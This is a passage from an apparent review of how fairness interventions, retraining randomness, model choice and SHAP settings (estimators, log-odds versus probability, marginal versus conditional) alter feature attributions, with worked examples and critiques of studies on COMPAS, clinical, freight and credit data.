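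Half of the 15,959 test cases is about 8,000 bleeds, many times more than the cohort contains. Anderson and Visweswaran don't mention rebalancing the data, but they must have copied bleeding cases or generated artificial ones. The test set is also about the size that rebalancing would produce. Matching the 23,915 patients who didn't bleed with an equal number of bleeding cases would give 47,830 cases, and a third of that is 15,943. Rebalancing is common with rare outcomes. Chaudhary and colleagues describe trying several ratios, including equal numbers, in *Machine Learning-Based Bleeding Risk Predictions in Atrial Fibrillation Patients*, a 2024 preprint of the original study.

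If the researchers copied cases before splitting the data, copies of the same patient could be in both the training and test sets, and a model could do well by memorising patients. This would explain why the random forest had an AUC of 0.99, when the best model in the original study, also a random forest, reached only 0.76. Rankings from models that have partly memorised their test cases may be stable for reasons that wouldn't apply in a hospital.

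Anderson and Visweswaran also suggest that how much accuracy a model loses when it is made fairer is related to sample size, because the loss was largest on the small infection dataset and almost zero on the large bleeding dataset. But copying may have inflated the size of the bleeding dataset, and its models were nearly fair to begin with.

### Fairness or retraining?

Exponentiated gradient reduction trains new models, and retraining can change a feature ranking even without a fairness constraint. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), retraining with a different random seed can change which feature ranks first, and 68% of 77 public datasets show this kind of instability. Anderson and Visweswaran report no comparison that would show how much of their shifts came from retraining alone.

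A simple way to make this comparison would have been to train, say, twenty ordinary random forests with different seeds on each dataset and calculate the correlations between their feature rankings. If two ordinary forests typically had a correlation of 0.98 on the COMPAS data, then 0.85 would be good evidence that the intervention changed the ranking. If they typically had a correlation of 0.85, the intervention would have caused no visible change beyond what different seeds produce.

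The two tree-based models on the bleeding data are the closest thing to a control. They had the lowest equalized odds differences before and after the intervention, so there was very little to correct. Their correlations were still only 0.93 and 0.95 overall, and 0.84 and 0.82 for non-Black patients. This suggests that some of the movement in the other models also comes from retraining, although the problems with the bleeding data make this a weak comparison.

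The difference between model types is also hard to interpret. Non-linear models may shift more because they have more ways to replace one feature with another, but they also change more under ordinary retraining than logistic regression does, since logistic regression usually reaches nearly the same weights each time. Anderson and Visweswaran used different SHAP estimators for different model types, and they don't specify how they explained the mixture of models that the intervention produces. Any of these could make a neural network look less stable than a logistic regression.

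### Stable at the top, less stable below

In *An ExplainableFair Framework for Prediction of Substance Use Disorder Treatment Completion*, Lucas, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a logistic regression to predict which patients would fail to complete addiction treatment, using 10,673 stays and outpatient courses at an American provider. They then continued training the same model with a penalty on the squared gaps in true positive and false positive rates. Because the fairer model started from the original's weights, a new random starting point can't explain the difference between them. They repeated this on ten random splits of the data, separately for race and for sex.

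The average of the two gaps fell from 0.073 to 0.030 for race and from 0.060 to 0.028 for sex. AUC fell by less than 0.01, but the model correctly classified only 75% of patients who completed treatment, down from 81%. Lucas and colleagues describe the five most important features as stable. These include a documented risk of leaving treatment irregularly and several measures of a patient's readiness to change. But one of the five, meeting treatment goals, became less important, while the patient's living conditions became more important.

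Features lower in the list moved more. In the race-fair model, days of intensive outpatient treatment rose the most, and the documented risk of relapse was among the features that fell the most. The study gives no rank correlation to compare directly with the 0.95 and 0.96 for logistic regression, but the results are compatible.

The study's published procedure computes importance by averaging SHAP values over patients without first taking their absolute values, which is a problem. For a linear score, that average is the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's means in the test and background data. After a random split, this difference is mostly due to chance. It would also be the same for the original and the fairer model, which would make their rankings look more alike than they should. The leading features make clinical sense, so the researchers may have used absolute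 values in practice.

Because days in continuing care became less important in the race-fair model, Lucas and colleagues suggest that the continuing care on offer may be less helpful to marginalised communities. The ranking can't support this conclusion, because it averages over all patients, about 90% of whom are white. The penalty also changes weights to equalise error rates, so a weight can fall even if the treatment helps everyone equally.

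### Race can become more important

In some studies, race rose in the feature ranking after a fairness intervention, though one might expect it to fall. *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction* (Afrose, Song and colleagues, 2022) tested a form of pre-processing that copies training cases from one demographic group if they have the rarer outcome, such as Asian patients who died within five years of a breast cancer diagnosis. The aim is to miss fewer such cases in that group.

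In the breast cancer model for Asian patients, two race features ranked fifth and sixth, higher than in the original model. In the lung cancer model for Black patients, race ranked 16th, but it wasn't in the original model's top 18. The researchers also tried giving the chosen cases more weight instead of copying them. For Asian patients with breast cancer, both methods produced the same top eight features. This agreement between separately trained models suggests that the intervention caused the shift, although each SHAP ranking came from one randomly chosen model.

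The top features changed much less in models that predict death in hospital, with only slight differences in order, but race and age weren't inputs to these models, so neither could rise. How Afrose and colleagues presented the results had a larger effect. The Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, enters the model as several columns. The scale ranked at the top when they added up the importance of those columns, but its parts ranked between 7th and 14th when they took the average instead.

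*On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) tested a different kind of intervention and found that it increased the relative importance of race on the COMPAS data. This can happen when a model uses race to compensate for the other features, much as a lender could add 0.2 to the scores of one group. A higher ranking for race therefore doesn't mean the intervention failed, and there is no general rule for whether race will rise or fall.

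### Changes that a ranking doesn't show

An explanation can change a great deal without any feature changing rank. Inácio and colleagues saw credit spread across features in their simulated loan data, which could be such a change. If three features had importances of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 before an intervention and 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31 after it, the leading feature would have lost much of its lead, but the rank correlation would still be 1. The high correlations for logistic regression don't rule out changes like this.

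The simulation covered 16 levels of bias, set by varying the size of the favoured group and how much the loan process boosted its scores. At all 16 levels, the constraint gave the fairest results for a model trained on all the data at once. The researchers published explanations only for the least and most biased settings, and saw attribution spread across features both in that model and in one updated after every 100 applicants. Since the applicants were simulated, the researchers could easily have computed global feature importance over thousands of them instead of explaining single applicants.

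In *Gender bias in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, Neufang, Akhrif and Beyan (2026) examined whether explanations for men and women become more alike when fairness is enforced. They used data on 757 people with the disease or with mild cognitive impairment. They applied a pre-processing method that transforms the features to weaken their correlation with sex, then trained a logistic regression. They explained it with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the original model's predictions around one case. Before the intervention, no feature was significant for both sexes. Afterwards, several were, including caregiving skills and shrinkage in one area of the brain.

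This result comes from only eight people, all of whom the model misdiagnosed before the intervention and diagnosed correctly afterwards. Because their predictions changed, their explanations were likely to change too. Explanations for the other 749 people might have changed much less. The original logistic regression was also already nearly fair, with an absolute equalized odds difference of 0.036. Neufang and colleagues trained their other main model with a different fairness method, but they report its SHAP values only after the intervention, so a before-and-after comparison isn't possible.

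The quality of explanations can also change. In *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023) trained text classifiers with five fairness methods. The classifiers identified either a person's medical occupation from a short biography or, from the facts of a court case, which human right a state had violated. The results are averages over three training runs.

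On the biographies, the overlap between the most influential words and those that people had marked as relevant fell from 52% to between 46% and 49%, depending on the method. On the court cases, where the comparison used whole paragraphs, the overlap rose slightly, from 49% to at most 51%. Scores on a faithfulness test barely changed on either task. The test checks whether the text with the highest attributions is enough to support the right prediction, but Brandl and colleagues ran it on a separate, larger model. The scores therefore show that the highlighted text was informative, but not necessarily that the classifier relied on it.

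Most of these methods also failed to make the classifiers fairer. Only one clearly narrowed the performance gap between men and women on the biographies, from 2.0 points to 1.0, and every method widened the gap between Eastern European and other states on the court cases. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the methods' side effects than of the effect of fairness.

Lenders often also need counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. In *Examining the Impact of Bias Mitigation on Credit Scoring* (2025), Ma, Fabian and Lessmann compared pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing methods on several lending datasets. Some methods made these explanations worse, while others improved them but sometimes reduced fairness. Their conference abstract gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

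Counterfactuals can change even when the SHAP values of the score don't. When the lender lowered the threshold for one group from −0.9 to −1.1, an applicant from that group with a score of −1.3 needed to raise her score by only 0.2 to be approved, instead of 0.4. Her SHAP values are the same, but the lender should now give her different advice.

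## Do equally accurate models of different kinds credit the same features?

Feature attributions for models that predict about equally well usually match on the one or two most important features and on the many that barely matter, but they often differ on the rest. This makes fairness interventions harder to judge, since most of them involve training a new model.

### The set of good models

The statistician Leo Breiman drew attention to the problem in a 2001 article, *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. He called it the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 Akira Kurosawa film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. He suggested averaging over the good models. According to *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021), a comment on the article, averaging makes predictions more stable but doesn't solve the underlying problem.

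Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned the idea into something an analyst can measure. They start with a class of models F, such as all linear models, and a reference model that predicts well. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose expected loss (its average error) exceeds the reference model's by no more than a tolerance ε:

R(ε) = { f in F : E[L(f)] ≤ E[L(f_ref)] + ε }

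They then calculate how much each model in the set relies on a feature by scrambling the feature, so that each case gets the value of another case picked at random, and dividing the model's error after scrambling by its error before. A result of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the feature, and a result of 2 means scrambling doubles the error. The lowest and highest results in the set form a range, which they call model class reliance. This measures how much a feature contributes to a model's accuracy, whereas SHAP measures how much it contributes to the model's output.

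The range can be wide even for very simple models. Suppose the lender's two features, income a and neighbourhood wealth b, each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The outcome is 0.5a + 0.5b plus random noise with variance 0.25. Among scores of the form wa + (1 − w)b, the expected squared error is

0.25 + 2(1 − 0.9)(w − 0.5)²

The best score has w = 0.5. If the lender accepts any score whose error is within 5% of the best, w can be anything from 0.25 to 0.75:

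| Weight on income | Weight on neighbourhood | Error | Error with income scrambled | Reliance on income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.2625 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.2625 | 1.35 | 5.1 |

The first and last scores are equally accurate, but neighbourhood matters most in one and income in the other. If the features were uncorrelated, the same tolerance would allow only weights from 0.42 to 0.58.

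Fisher and colleagues used their method to study COMPAS, whose formula is secret. They built models that predict a defendant's COMPAS score and looked at how much the accurate ones could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies are probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one accurate model in their class relies on these features as much as COMPAS does, which they couldn't check without the formula.

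### Four models with the same accuracy

The range above covers a single class of models. Biecek, Baniecki and colleagues (2023), in *Performance is not enough*, constructed an example with four classes, which they call the Rashomon quartet. They simulated data with three inputs, each pair correlated at 0.9. The outcome is sin((3x₁ + x₂)/5) plus noise, so x₃ plays no part in it. All four models explained 72.9% of the variation in the outcome on separate test data, but they used the inputs differently:

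| Model | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Strongest | Less than a third of x₁'s weight | Small negative weight, not statistically significant |
| Decision tree | The only input used | Not used | Not used |
| Random forest | Strongest | About half as strong as x₁ | About half as strong as x₁ |
| Neural network | Strong | As strong as x₁ | Changes direction over its range |

The differences come from how each model learns. A decision tree picks the most useful input at each split, so it tends to use x₁ instead of the inputs correlated with it. A random forest restricts its trees to random selections of inputs, so they can use x₃ when x₁ is left out.

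Biecek and colleagues compared the models by plotting how the average output changes as one input varies, rather than by using SHAP. SHAP would also show a difference, at least in the version that ignores correlations, because that version gives no credit to inputs a model doesn't use. The researchers designed the data to produce disagreement and adjusted the models until their accuracy matched, so the quartet proves that such disagreement is possible but doesn't show how common it is.

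### Six models of the same shipments

The most detailed comparison on real data is *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (Balfaqih and Arief, November 2026). It used records of 5,964 shipments of HIV medicines, test kits and other health supplies from an American aid programme. Its models predict whether a shipment went by air or by surface (truck or ship). They use 47 features: the shipment's quantity, value, unit price and weight, and 43 yes-or-no features for its destination country and product group. Always predicting air would be right 75.8% of the time.

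They trained six models on each of 100 random splits of the data and computed SHAP values for the first 20 splits. They used KernelSHAP for every model, so the SHAP estimator can't explain the differences, though it might in Anderson and Visweswaran's comparison.

| Model | Mean accuracy | Features with the most credit |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, 2 neurons | 83.3% | Destinations and product groups |
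| Logistic regression | 84.3% | Destinations and product groups |
| Neural network, 8 neurons | 84.4% | Destinations and product groups |
| Neural network, 3 layers of 64 neurons | 85.0% | Quantity, price, weight and value |
| Gradient boosting | 86.7% | Quantity, price, weight and value |
| Random forest | 86.8% | Quantity, price, weight and value |

Whether the models agree depends on the measure. The rank correlations between their full feature rankings were high, from 0.83 to 0.98. But the mean top-5 overlap (shared features divided by distinct features across two models' top-5 lists) was only 0.44, about what two models would get if they shared three of their top five features. The overlap ranged from 0.11 (one shared feature) to 1.00 (all five). Balfaqih and Arief averaged each model's importances over the 20 splits before comparing models, so chance differences between training runs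 probably account for little of this disagreement.

Balfaqih and Arief also tested whether each model depends on the features that its explanation ranks highest. When they replaced a model's top five features with their average values, its predicted probabilities changed by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared with 4.7 points for five random features. A yes-or-no feature can't take an average value, so they repeated the test with values drawn at random from the training data and got similar results, 19.3 and 5.9 points. They conclude that the disagreement between explanations reflects real differences between the models. This is probably right for the large differences, but the test is too coarse to confirm the exact order of the features. If the fifth and sixth features swapped places, the result might barely change, but the top-5 overlap would fall from 1.00 to 0.67.

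The models also weren't quite equally accurate. The random forest outperformed the linear and neural models by 1.8 to 3.5 percentage points, a gap that was highly consistent across splits. With a tolerance of one point, only the two tree ensembles would be in the same Rashomon set. The three most accurate models gave more weight to the shipment's own attributes, while the three least accurate gave more to destinations and product groups, so the overlap of 0.44 partly reflects differences between better and worse models.

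### Why the two measures disagree

A rank correlation gives every feature equal weight, so with 47 features, or the 210 in the bleeding data, it can stay high even when the top features have changed.

The correlation can also fall while the top features stay the same. If the 17 most important features kept their ranks and the other 30 were ordered at random each time, the expected correlation would be only 0.74, even though the top five would never change. Many features in the freight data could vary in rank like those 30. Fourteen of the 38 countries had fewer than 20 shipments each, and Balfaqih and Arief explained only 100 test shipments per model and split. For each of these 14 countries, most samples would include no shipments there, so the country's importance would be close to zero and its rank mostly due to chance.

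Logistic regression had the most stable full ranking of features from one split to the next, with an average correlation of 0.917, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for the two tree ensembles. But the tree ensembles had the most stable top five features, with an overlap of 0.80 for gradient boosting and 0.76 for the random forest, because their rankings varied mainly among the unimportant features. The small baseline neural network had a top-five overlap of only 0.38.

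### How much does retraining change by itself?

The tree ensembles' rankings changed about as much between ordinary training runs as some rankings did after a fairness intervention. Anderson and Visweswaran's tree-based models on the COMPAS data had correlations of 0.85 and 0.88 after the intervention, higher than the 0.76 to 0.79 for the freight ensembles, which had no fairness constraint. But the datasets are very different, since COMPAS has nine features and no long tail of irrelevant ones. Balfaqih and Arief also changed the training data and the explained cases between freight runs.

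Feature rankings varied much less in a study of credit card defaults. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 XGBoost models with different random seeds, using 30,000 accounts in Taiwan and 79 features. The models performed almost equally well, with AUCs from 0.774 to 0.781. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among many rankings and is 1 when they are identical, was 0.9775, equivalent to an average rank correlation of 0.977 between two models. A correlation of 0.88 after a fairness intervention would be a clear change from that level.

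Retraining can therefore change a ranking a lot or very little, depending on the data and on what differs between runs, so a lender can't use a baseline from another study.

Some feature ranks in the credit study also varied widely despite the high overall agreement. The customer's credit limit ranked first in 96 of the 100 models and second in the other four. But a feature in the middle of the list, whether the customer used revolving credit in August 2005, took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. The bottom of the list was very stable because some features apply to very few accounts. The feature that always came last, which marks an eight-month payment delay in April 2005, applied to only two. Features like this raise Kendall's W without making the explanations more useful.

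Several random choices go into training a neural network, and a September 2026 study separated their effects. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained groups of 100 networks in which they varied one of three things:

- the initial weights
- the order of the training cases
- dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training

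In a fourth group, they varied all three. They measured how many of their most important features two networks shared when both were nearly as accurate as the best in their group and made the same prediction for a given case.

On three tabular datasets, networks with different initial weights generally agreed least about which features mattered. Varying the initial weights, case order and dropout together gave similarly low agreement, while varying only case order or only dropout gave higher agreement. The differences were smaller on two image datasets, but Apicella and colleagues can't tell whether this is due to the images or to the different type of network they used for them. They used four attribution methods other than SHAP. Whenever they held the initial weights fixed, they used the same random seed, so the results for case order and dropout could partly depend on that one starting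 point.

Their results also show that the size of a Rashomon set is a poor guide to how much its models' attributions differ. On the tabular data, varying the initial weights usually produced the fewest networks within a given tolerance of the best, but those networks had the most varied attributions.

A lender that retrains its model for fairness from new random weights introduces what seems to be the largest source of variation in feature attributions, at least for neural networks on tabular data. Continuing from the old weights, as Lucas and colleagues did with their logistic regression, would avoid this.

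In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) had already shown that initial weights alone can change a network's attributions. They trained 100 networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on a set of news articles, varying only the initial weights, and kept those whose accuracy was within five percentage points of the best. These networks gave almost indistinguishable outputs, but their attributions often differed greatly. Müller and colleagues warn against storing an explanation from one model and using it for another, even if the two perform similarly. Their warning would apply to the lender's January explanation even if the March retraining had nothing to do with fairness.

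### What different models agree on

Different models often rank the same feature first even when the rest of their rankings have little in common. Mahdian, Ender and Pardy (2026), in *Cross-Model Consistency of Feature Importance in Electrospinning*, compared 21 models of electrospinning, which uses high voltage to draw a polymer solution into very thin fibres. The models predict fibre diameter from four settings, using data from 96 experiments. All 21 ranked the concentration of the solution first, which makes physical sense because concentration determines how viscous the solution is.

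The mean rank correlation between models was 0.584. If all the models agreed on the first feature and put the other three in random order, the expected correlation would be 0.6. In other words, once concentration is set aside, the models agreed no more than chance. The published means and standard deviations are enough to work out how often each setting took each rank:

| Setting | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
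|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution concentration | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flow rate | 0 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Voltage | 0 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Distance to the collector | 0 | 2 | 15 | 4 |

An engineer who trained only one of these models could easily have concluded that flow rate was the second most important setting or the least important, depending on the model. But not all of the models predicted well. The best tree ensembles explained nearly 90% of the variation in diameter, while the linear models did only moderately well and the neural networks were unstable. There may be less disagreement among the good models, and Mahdian and colleagues report higher correlations within the tree-based family.

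Balfaqih and Arief also found that the quantity shipped and whether the destination was Nigeria were leading features in every freight model. For one shipment of test kits to Nigeria, all six models predicted transport by air with near certainty and gave the destination the largest positive SHAP value.

More data may bring explanations closer together. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, chose the three best models for each of five datasets and trained them on increasingly large samples, starting with 16 cases. With fewer than 128 cases, the SHAP values varied a lot. As the samples grew, the models' explanations grew more alike on three datasets: COMPAS, diabetes and heart disease. The exceptions were a dataset on which the models barely predicted better than chance and one with only 100 cases, on which their explanations were similar almost from the start.

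This convergence is partly built into the method, because Poiret and colleagues defined the consensus as the average explanation from the same models at the largest sample size. They also measured whether a model's explanations became more consistent across retrainings on different parts of the data. This measure doesn't depend on the consensus, but the increase was statistically significant only for COMPAS after correction for multiple tests.

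Two kinds of model can disagree even with unlimited data. Biecek and colleagues give an example with one input, x, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and an outcome that rises steeply near zero and then levels off. They fit a straight line through zero and a step function that gives one value for negative inputs and the opposite value for positive ones. The best line and the best step function have exactly the same error, but at x = 0.1 the line predicts 0.13 and the step function predicts 0.73. Because both models have only one input and an average prediction of zero, these predictions are also the SHAP values of x.

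When different models' explanations agree, that can be a sign that the explanations are true of the world as well as of the models. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, tested SHAP and LIME on simulated data where they knew how each feature affected the outcome. Equally accurate models could give quite different explanations, mostly when features were correlated. The more the explanations of accurate models agreed, the closer they tended to be to the truth, especially about which features mattered most. Agreement between the models' predictions was a weaker guide. But accurate models can also share a mistake. In the simulated subscription data discussed earlier, any model that predicted renewals well would probably have credited bug reports.

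*The Attribution Impossibility* proves that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once, so some disagreement is unavoidable.

### Many models can be equally accurate and equally fair

A fairness constraint might reduce the disagreement, because fewer models are both accurate and fair than are accurate. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a survey of 80 papers, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) extend the definition of a Rashomon set to cover this case. Under their definition, two models belong to the same set if they are close enough on every chosen measure of performance, which can include fairness as well as accuracy.

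Adding a requirement can only remove models from a fixed list of candidates, but if it removes the best one, several others may tie for its place. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, show this with a rule that gives a positive prediction to everyone above a threshold on a single input. Without a fairness constraint, only a threshold of 0 has the lowest error, and the gaps in true and false positive rates there average 0.15. If the limit is 0.10, the threshold has to move, and one threshold below 0 and one above it are equally fair and equally accurate. Everyone whose input lies between those two thresholds gets a positive prediction under one rule and a negative prediction under the other.

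Long and colleagues found a similar effect in an experiment on predicting student performance. They trained random forests with different seeds, and the predictions for individual students mostly agreed. After a fairness intervention, predictions remained consistent for about half of the students, but for 20% they agreed across seeds little more often than chance. The accuracy and fairness scores did not reveal this. The interventions they studied include exponentiated gradient reduction and the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues. Both can randomise decisions, so some of the disagreement may come from this randomness rather than from differences between the trained models.

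They also prove that, in the worst case, the disagreement is almost unlimited. If ten models are each wrong about 10% of people, and equally often in each group, their mistakes could fall on ten sets of people with no overlap. Every person would then get conflicting predictions from models that are equally accurate and, by this measure, perfectly fair. The proof allows any kind of model, so it doesn't show that real models disagree nearly this much.

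Different fairness methods can also change different people's outcomes. *When mitigating bias is unfair* (Krco, Laugel and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of two models that close the same gap between men and women. One refuses a man whom the original model accepted, and the other accepts a woman whom the original model refused. The two have the same fairness and accuracy scores, but the first accepts a third of applicants and the second accepts two thirds.

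Krco and colleagues compared fairness methods on five datasets, after tuning them to similar accuracy and fairness. In every case, less than 9% of the people whose prediction was changed from the original model's by at least one method had it changed by all of them. On a credit dataset, with demographic parity as the target, the share was less than 2%. This measure makes the methods look more different than a pairwise comparison would, because one unusual method is enough to shrink the overlap.

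They also ran each method ten times. On a census income dataset, exponentiated gradient reduction changed an average of 18.9% of predictions per run, but only 0.06% of people had their prediction changed in all ten runs. The same method was much more consistent on COMPAS, where it changed an average of 31.1% of predictions per run and 29.7% of people had their prediction changed in all ten. A method that reverses the original model's least confident predictions affected the same people in every run on all five datasets because it involves no randomness.

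Researchers are still working on how to measure this kind of arbitrariness. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) searches the Rashomon set for less discriminatory models of reoffending when there are more than two demographic groups. It also derives a lower bound on the expected consistency of such models' predictions.

These results concern predictions, but they also affect attributions, because SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. Suppose two fair models each approve half of the background cases, but one approves an applicant whom the other refuses. Her SHAP values add up to +0.5 under the first model and −0.5 under the second, so at least one feature must have a different SHAP value. The lender could meet its fairness target with either model, but its choice would determine both whether she was approved and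 what explanation she received.

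## How much of the disagreement comes from the explanation method?

Two feature rankings can differ even when they explain the same model. Software often estimates SHAP values instead of computing them exactly, and the analyst has to choose which output to explain and how to fill in unknown features. In a test on global rankings, estimation error caused about a tenth as much disagreement as retraining did. For individual people in large datasets, it sometimes caused more. The analyst's choices can reverse a ranking, even though they aren't errors.

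### Three ways to compute SHAP values

KernelSHAP works with any model. It takes many sets of features, calculates the average prediction v(B) for each set B, and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. The regression's coefficients are the SHAP values. They are exact for the chosen background data if the regression covers every possible set, which is feasible for the nine features in the COMPAS data (512 sets). The 210 features in the bleeding data have more than 10⁶³ sets, so KernelSHAP has to sample them, and the SHAP values it produces depend on which sets it draws.

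*Verified SHAP* (2026) found that KernelSHAP couldn't match the accuracy of an exact method for neural networks within the available memory, and noted that a single run doesn't show how much the estimates vary. Errors are easy to miss if the test model is linear. Balfaqih and Arief used KernelSHAP on logistic regression and matched the exact values almost perfectly, but KernelSHAP fits a linear regression, which can recover a linear model from relatively few sets of features.

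TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute SHAP values exactly and quickly. If the analyst supplies background data, it can fill in unknown features as in the loan example. Without background data, it uses a "path-dependent" rule by default, according to *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025). This rule follows the applicant's branch when a tree splits on a known feature, and otherwise follows both branches, weighting each by how many training cases took it.

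The path-dependent rule can give different attributions for two trees that make identical decisions. Suppose a tree approves only applicants with both a high income and a low debt ratio. Of ten training cases, four have both, four have neither, and two have one each. An applicant with both gets these SHAP values:

| Method | Income | Debt ratio |
|---|---|---|
| With the ten cases as background data | 0.30 | 0.30 |
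| Path-dependent, tree splits on income first | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on debt ratio first | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Retraining a forest could therefore change its path-dependent attributions without changing its predictions. Anderson and Visweswaran don't report which rule they used for their random forests and XGBoost models.

DeepSHAP approximates SHAP values for neural networks. It compares the network's output for an applicant with its output for a background case, and traces the difference back through the layers. Suppose a unit in the network outputs a + b − 1 when that is positive and zero otherwise. If a and b are both 0 for the background case, and a = 2 and b = 1 for the applicant, the unit's output rises from 0 to 2. DeepSHAP divides this rise in proportion to the changes in the inputs, so a gets 1.33 and b gets 0.67. The exact SHAP values are 1.5 and 0.5.

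These estimators can still produce similar rankings. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that, for tree-based models on German credit data, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP ranked the same ten features highest and gave seven features the same rank.

### Log-odds or probability

Many classifiers that output a probability p first compute the log-odds, which is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and then convert it to p. An analyst can explain either output, but the two explanations may rank the features differently.

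Suppose a lender's model starts from log-odds of +1.5 for a high income and −1.5 for a low one, and subtracts 10 for a recent bankruptcy. Half of the applicants have a high income, and one in ten in each income group has been bankrupt. With all of these applicants as background, the global importances are:

| Output explained | Bankruptcy | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1.80 | 1.50 |
| Probability of repayment | 0.09 | 0.29 |

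Bankruptcy ranks first on the log-odds scale because its full drop of 10 counts toward the ranking. On the probability scale, a bankrupt applicant's chance of repayment can't fall below zero, and bankruptcy affects few people, so income ranks first.

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows a similar change in the order of important features when it converts one model's explanations from log-odds to probabilities. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) finds that even the sign of a feature's SHAP value can depend on whether the analyst explains a credit model's log-odds, probability or final decision. Log-odds and probability explanations no longer disagree when the model's output varies little, because the conversion is nearly a straight line over a short range.

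Default settings can distort comparisons between kinds of model. TreeSHAP's defaults explain the log-odds of an XGBoost classifier but the probability from a typical random forest. An analyst who keeps both defaults could get different feature rankings even if the two models gave everyone the same probability.

### Marginal or conditional SHAP

Marginal SHAP ignores correlations between features when it handles unknown ones, while conditional SHAP accounts for them. The difference is clearest when a model uses only one of two correlated features.

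Suppose a score equals income and does not depend on neighbourhood wealth. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. An applicant has a value of −1 for each. Marginal SHAP attributes −1 to income and 0 to neighbourhood wealth.

If conditional SHAP reveals her neighbourhood first, her expected income, and so her expected score, falls to −0.9. Revealing her income then lowers the score by another 0.1. In the other order, income accounts for the whole −1. Averaging the two orders gives −0.55 for income and −0.45 for neighbourhood, so almost half of the credit goes to a feature that the model ignores.

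The choice also affects how much a fairness intervention seems to change a model. Take the earlier score of 0.6a + 0.4b, which became 0.7a + 0.1b after retraining, and again let the features have a correlation of 0.9. For the same applicant:

| Version of SHAP | Model | Income | Neighbourhood | Neighbourhood's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Original | −0.60 | −0.40 | 40% |
| Marginal | Retrained | −0.70 | −0.10 | 12.5% |
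| Conditional | Original | −0.51 | −0.49 | 49% |
| Conditional | Retrained | −0.43 | −0.37 | 46% |

Marginal SHAP shows that the retrained model relies much less on the proxy. Conditional SHAP values barely change, because neighbourhood still carries information about income, which the model uses. Marginal SHAP is therefore the better choice for finding out what an intervention did to a model.

Researchers disagree about which version is better in general. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recounts, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend marginal SHAP for almost all uses because the conditional version confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional SHAP for risk management because the marginal version tests the model on unrealistic cases, such as an applicant with a very low income in the richest neighbourhood. A model may behave strangely on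 such cases because it had few or none to learn from. The most common software packages use the marginal version, according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026).

In one comparison on real data, the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP seemed to make no difference. The comparison first appeared in *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) and is included in Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). It used linear models on four prediction tasks from US census data: income, employment, mobility and travel time. A second linear model, the "inspector", was trained to predict from the SHAP values which of two racial groups a person belonged to. On the income task, the inspector's AUC was 0.736438 with marginal SHAP and 0.736439 with conditional SHAP. The results on the other three tasks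 were equally close.

The two versions may still rank features differently. For a linear model, both are normally weighted sums of the same inputs, so a linear inspector can get much the same information from either, even if the attributions differ greatly.

The inspector's weights on the individual features were also almost identical between the two versions on the income task, apart from one reversed sign that looks like a misprint. This is harder to explain, because age, marital status and family relationship are correlated, so the two versions should have produced visibly different attributions and weights. Perhaps the software's conditional setting had no effect in this experiment.

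### Explaining one model several times

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much explanations vary when the model and the person stay the same. They ran KernelSHAP five times for each person, with 100 newly drawn background cases each time, and compared every pair of runs. The results below are for FT-Transformer, a neural network whose top three features changed more often than those of the other four kinds of model they tested.

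| Dataset | People | Features | Leading feature differed | Same top three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 4.4% | 72% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 5.9% | 70% |
| Census income | 45,960 | 8 | Not reported | 76% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 42.9% | 51% |

On the last dataset, which concerns serious late payment, two explanations of the same prediction often had different top features. The attributions changed only slightly, but many were so close in value that this reordered them.

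A confident prediction can also have an unstable explanation. The network gave one applicant in the German data a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. No feature ranked in her top three in more than three of the five runs, and her number of existing loans ranked anywhere from second to eleventh. She was unusual, since the typical applicant in that dataset had three features that ranked in the top three in at least four runs.

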